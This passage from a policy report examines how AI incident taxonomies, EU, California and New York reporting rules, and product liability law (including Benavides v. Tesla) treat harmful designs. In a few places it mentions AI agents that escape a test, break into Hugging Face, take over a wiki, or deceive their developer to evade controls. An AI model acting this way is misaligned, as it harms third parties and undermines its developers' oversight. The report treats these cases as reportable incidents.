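Sidhu and colleagues defend the use of many classification schemes. They argue that different taxonomies can coexist because people use them to answer different questions. They think conflicting definitions of an incident do cause trouble, because the definition determines what people must report. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. The Tempe crash supports this view, since a researcher studying road deaths needs CSET's harm categories and an engineer needs the technical cause.

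A researcher who compares causes across these schemes may be comparing different collections of incidents, because the same incident often isn't labeled under all of them. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the database had more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had CSET's harm labels and 188 had GMF's, so at most about a quarter could have had both. MIT's AI Incident Tracker applies its own taxonomies to the database's records, but Sidhu and colleagues found in 2026 that no taxonomy had been applied to the full database.

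Labels also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues note that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy based on the technology of several years ago. Questions about decisions should stay useful for longer, because investigators can ask who chose a setting in a spreadsheet formula or in an AI agent.

An extra field for decisions could use GMF's labels "known" and "potential". For Tempe, a coder could enter "Uber disabled the Volvo's automatic braking" as known, quote the NTSB, and add that Uber later found a way to keep it on. For Kiro, "Amazon chose not to require a second approval" would be only potential, because Amazon may never have considered requiring one. Sidhu and colleagues recommend preserving the records that could settle such questions, including records of design changes made after deployment, accepted risks, and how staff approve changes or raise concerns.

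Most entries would start blank, since journalists seldom see those records. Paeth and colleagues expect some facts to remain unavailable even when the law requires companies to report, because logs can be incomplete or lost. The blanks would still be useful, because researchers could count how often the public never learned whether anyone had made a choice.

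## How reporting rules and liability law treat harmful designs

Incident databases have to leave a cause blank when nobody has made it public, but a law can force the company to explain it. The European Union (EU), California and New York now require AI companies to report certain incidents. Each law defines which incidents count, so a company may not have to explain harm from a system that was working as planned. The injured person can still sue, and under product liability law a court can judge the design itself.

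### Three definitions of an incident

The OECD's definition of an AI incident covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system. Because it lists "use" separately from "malfunction", it includes harm from a system that did what its makers intended. The OECD can't compel anyone to report. Sidhu and colleagues explain that it offers the definition as a benchmark for governments and companies.

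The EU AI Act's *Article 73* does impose a duty. Companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must report any "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
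- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act doesn't define "incident", and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is inconsistent about harmful designs. It describes an incident as a "not planned/programmed deviation" in performance, which would exclude a system that worked as planned. But its examples include an electricity system that uses a proxy for household income and so cuts off power to poor areas, and a lending model that uses postcodes and rejects people from minority neighbourhoods. Both systems could be working as planned. A company could therefore cite the description to argue that it doesn't have to report such a system, and a regulator could cite the examples to argue that it does.

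The draft covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes incidents caused by "unexpected errors by the system-users". A company that blames operator error may therefore decide it has nothing to report, and the authorities may never learn enough to challenge that decision. EU medical device law is stricter. Its definition of an incident, which the draft quotes in a footnote, includes "use-error due to ergonomic features", so a mistake caused by a confusing control panel counts as a problem with the device.

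California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies only to developers of very large models and covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are theft of a model and loss of control over it, when either leads to death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The third kind doesn't require a malfunction, since a model that helped someone build a biological weapon might be answering questions as its developer had trained it to. But most harmful designs wouldn't do that much damage. New York has adopted the same definition.

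The table applies the three definitions to four earlier cases, as if the rules had been in force at the time.

| Case | OECD | EU, Article 73 | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's crash in Tempe | Yes, a death | No, vehicles have their own rules | No, not a large general-purpose model |
| England's exam grades | Perhaps, if the formula counts as AI and breached pupils' rights | Perhaps, on the same conditions | No |
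| Adam Raine's death | Yes, if ChatGPT contributed | Doubtful, since a general chatbot may not be high-risk | Probably not |
| Hugging Face break-in | Probably, as harm to property | Doubtful, though a separate duty covers general-purpose models | Depends on whether agents deceived OpenAI in a way that raised catastrophic risk |

### What a company has to explain

Under SB 53, an incident report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the company was using the model internally. The report doesn't have to explain why the incident happened. A company normally has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

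In the EU, companies must report a disruption of critical infrastructure by a high-risk system within two days, a death within ten and most other incidents within 15. The first report can be incomplete. The company must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission's template includes the question "What went wrong with the system?" and leaves a definite root cause to the final report. That question suits a bug better than a harmful design, because a company whose system worked as planned could honestly answer that nothing went wrong.

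Companies behind the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. A voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. Ezell and colleagues noted that its third draft required the "chain of events" and a "root cause analysis" but did not explain how to do one. The final code, published in July 2025, kept both requirements. Companies that follow it must report what the model produced, what inputs and other factors contributed, and which safeguards failed or were bypassed, but they could do so without revealing who had decided to leave a safeguard off.

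### What is in force in Europe

The EU postponed much of the AI Act shortly before it was due to apply. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The Council of the EU's text (2026) delays the main requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys.

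The amendment doesn't list Article 73 among the delayed provisions. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus* therefore treats the duty to report as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in products such as lifts. But the delayed sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so a company probably can't yet be sure that it has to report. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the Commission's final guidance to apply from the same August date.

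High-risk systems already on sale when the main rules begin will mostly escape the Act unless their makers significantly change the design. This spares companies from rebuilding old products, but it also means a harmful design can stay outside the rules because nobody has touched it. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.)

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market, including GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case.

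Since 2 December 2026, the EU AI Act has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies even if no incident has occurred, and it doesn't depend on whether the company calls the images a bug.

### Reports that may not have been required

OpenAI has told European regulators about incidents that may not have met the legal definition. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) used the Hugging Face break-in to argue for better rules on sharing information. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, October 2026) argued that the Act did require OpenAI to report the break-in, but that it might not cover similar future incidents.

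One reason for doubt is an exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in the real world, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear what happens when a model escapes from a closed test. Exempting an experiment that stays in a laboratory makes sense, but it makes little sense to exempt one that has broken into another company's systems, since the harm to the victim is the same whether or not the model had been released.

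In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had also reported its agents' takeover of a dormant German wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed and no known breach of fundamental rights occurred. Hennis suggests that a narrow reading of the law would have fit poorly with OpenAI's recent promise to disclose more. The code of practice may also have encouraged OpenAI to report, because it states that reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The code also asks companies to consider near misses when they reassess risks, whereas the Act doesn't mention near misses.

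The Commission then asked for more than the definitions require. According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response.

The AI Omnibus also strengthens the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The office now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as those that are part of a very large online platform. ChatGPT fits the first description and Grok on X fits both. The office's inspectors can copy records and ask employees to explain them, and the office can order a company to preserve documents. It could use these powers to find out why a company made a design choice, which the reporting forms don't cover.

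### How courts judge a design

American courts mainly use two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in a foreseeable way. The risk-utility test asks whether the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits. Many states that use this test require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, meaning a practical change that would have made the product safer at an acceptable cost.

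Suppose a carmaker sells 200,000 cars with a steering feature meant for motorways, but drivers can switch it on anywhere. Over the cars' lifetime, drivers using it on other roads have 12 fatal crashes. If they had steered for themselves on the same trips, they would have had four. The carmaker could have prevented the other eight by adding a lock that uses a digital map to disable the feature on those roads. The lock would have cost $50 a car, or $10 million in total, and drivers would have lost convenience worth $100 a car, or $20 million. If preventing a fatal crash is valued at $10 million, the lock's benefit is $80 million and its total cost is $30 million, so the design without it fails the test.

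If the same drivers would instead have had ten fatal crashes without the feature, the lock would prevent only two, a benefit of $20 million, and the carmaker could defend leaving it out. The lock pays for itself only if it prevents more than three fatal crashes, so a trial might depend on how safely people drive without the feature. Juries seldom work from such exact figures, but lawyers argue over the same quantities.

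The consumer-expectation test depends on what drivers believed the feature could do, not on these numbers. The product's name and advertising may have influenced those beliefs.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at the end of the road at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

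Tesla's manual said the steering feature was for controlled-access motorways, but the car let McGee use it on a road with a junction. Tesla had reason to consider a limit, because two years earlier, after Joshua Brown's death, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. General Motors' Super Cruise, which used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, already worked only on mapped motorways, so a limit was technically possible.

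Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the manufacturing defect claim but let the jury hear the claims about design and warnings. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, made up of about $42.6 million as its share of the $129 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled separately. In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, so Tesla would have to take its objections to an appeals court.

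Tesla blamed McGee alone. It argued that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. This is a good reply to the complaint that Autopilot should have braked, but a weaker one to the complaint that Autopilot should not have been available there. McGee might not have reached for his phone if he had known he had to steer the car himself, though many drivers do so anyway and he might have too.

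The jury could blame both the driver and Tesla, whereas in Tempe the NTSB had ranked Uber's failings below the operator's inattention. The percentages a jury assigns aren't precise, but dividing fault this way lets it consider the design even when the driver made an obvious mistake. Florida doesn't require proof of a reasonable alternative design, so the verdict doesn't show that Tesla would have lost in a state that does.

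### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new product liability directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use and the effects of a system's ability to keep learning after its sale. A maker can also be liable for a defect caused by its own later update or by its failure to supply a security update.

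The directive makes it easier to get evidence. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the company can try to prove otherwise. This could matter in cases like Tesla's. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that Tesla had said it couldn't find key data from the crash, and that an expert hired by the victims' lawyers then recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding anything.

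The directive still makes bugs easier to prove than harmful designs. A court must presume a defect if an "obvious malfunction" caused the harm during foreseeable use. This presumption doesn't help someone harmed by a product that worked as planned. However, courts can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely.

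The directive is harder on manufacturers than Florida law when a defective product and a third person both cause the harm. The manufacturer owes the victim full compensation and can then try to recover part of it from the other person. On the Benavides figures, Tesla would have owed all $129 million rather than 33% of it. The directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, though, and European courts usually award much less for deaths and injuries.

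### Does liability make companies less candid?

Companies already know that lawyers can quote a post-mortem against them, and the risk-utility test increases that risk. If an engineer writes that the team considered a safer setting and rejected it, colleagues learn what they need to know, but a claimant can also cite that setting as a possible alternative design. A lawyer might therefore sensibly advise the team to write less.

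American law gives a company more protection for repairing a product than for explaining what went wrong with it. Under federal evidence rules, a claimant can't use a later repair to prove that the original design was defective, because lawmakers didn't want to discourage repairs. Many courts don't extend this protection to the company's own analysis of the failure, so a company may find it safer to fix a design quietly than to publish the reasons. For transport accidents, Congress has addressed this by barring the NTSB's conclusions from lawsuits for damages, while still letting courts hear the facts its investigators gathered.

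The best evidence against the objection comes from medicine. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation where the hospitals were at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. Because the hospitals paid patients as well as telling them about errors, an AI company that published a post-mortem without compensating victims might not see the same effect.

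There is little evidence about AI companies. OpenAI's continued disclosures aren't conclusive, because a company might publish the failures it can explain and omit the rest. Nobody seems to have compared what AI companies write internally before and after they are sued. The EU's disclosure rule penalizes companies for withholding documents, but it doesn't cover what engineers decided not to write down.
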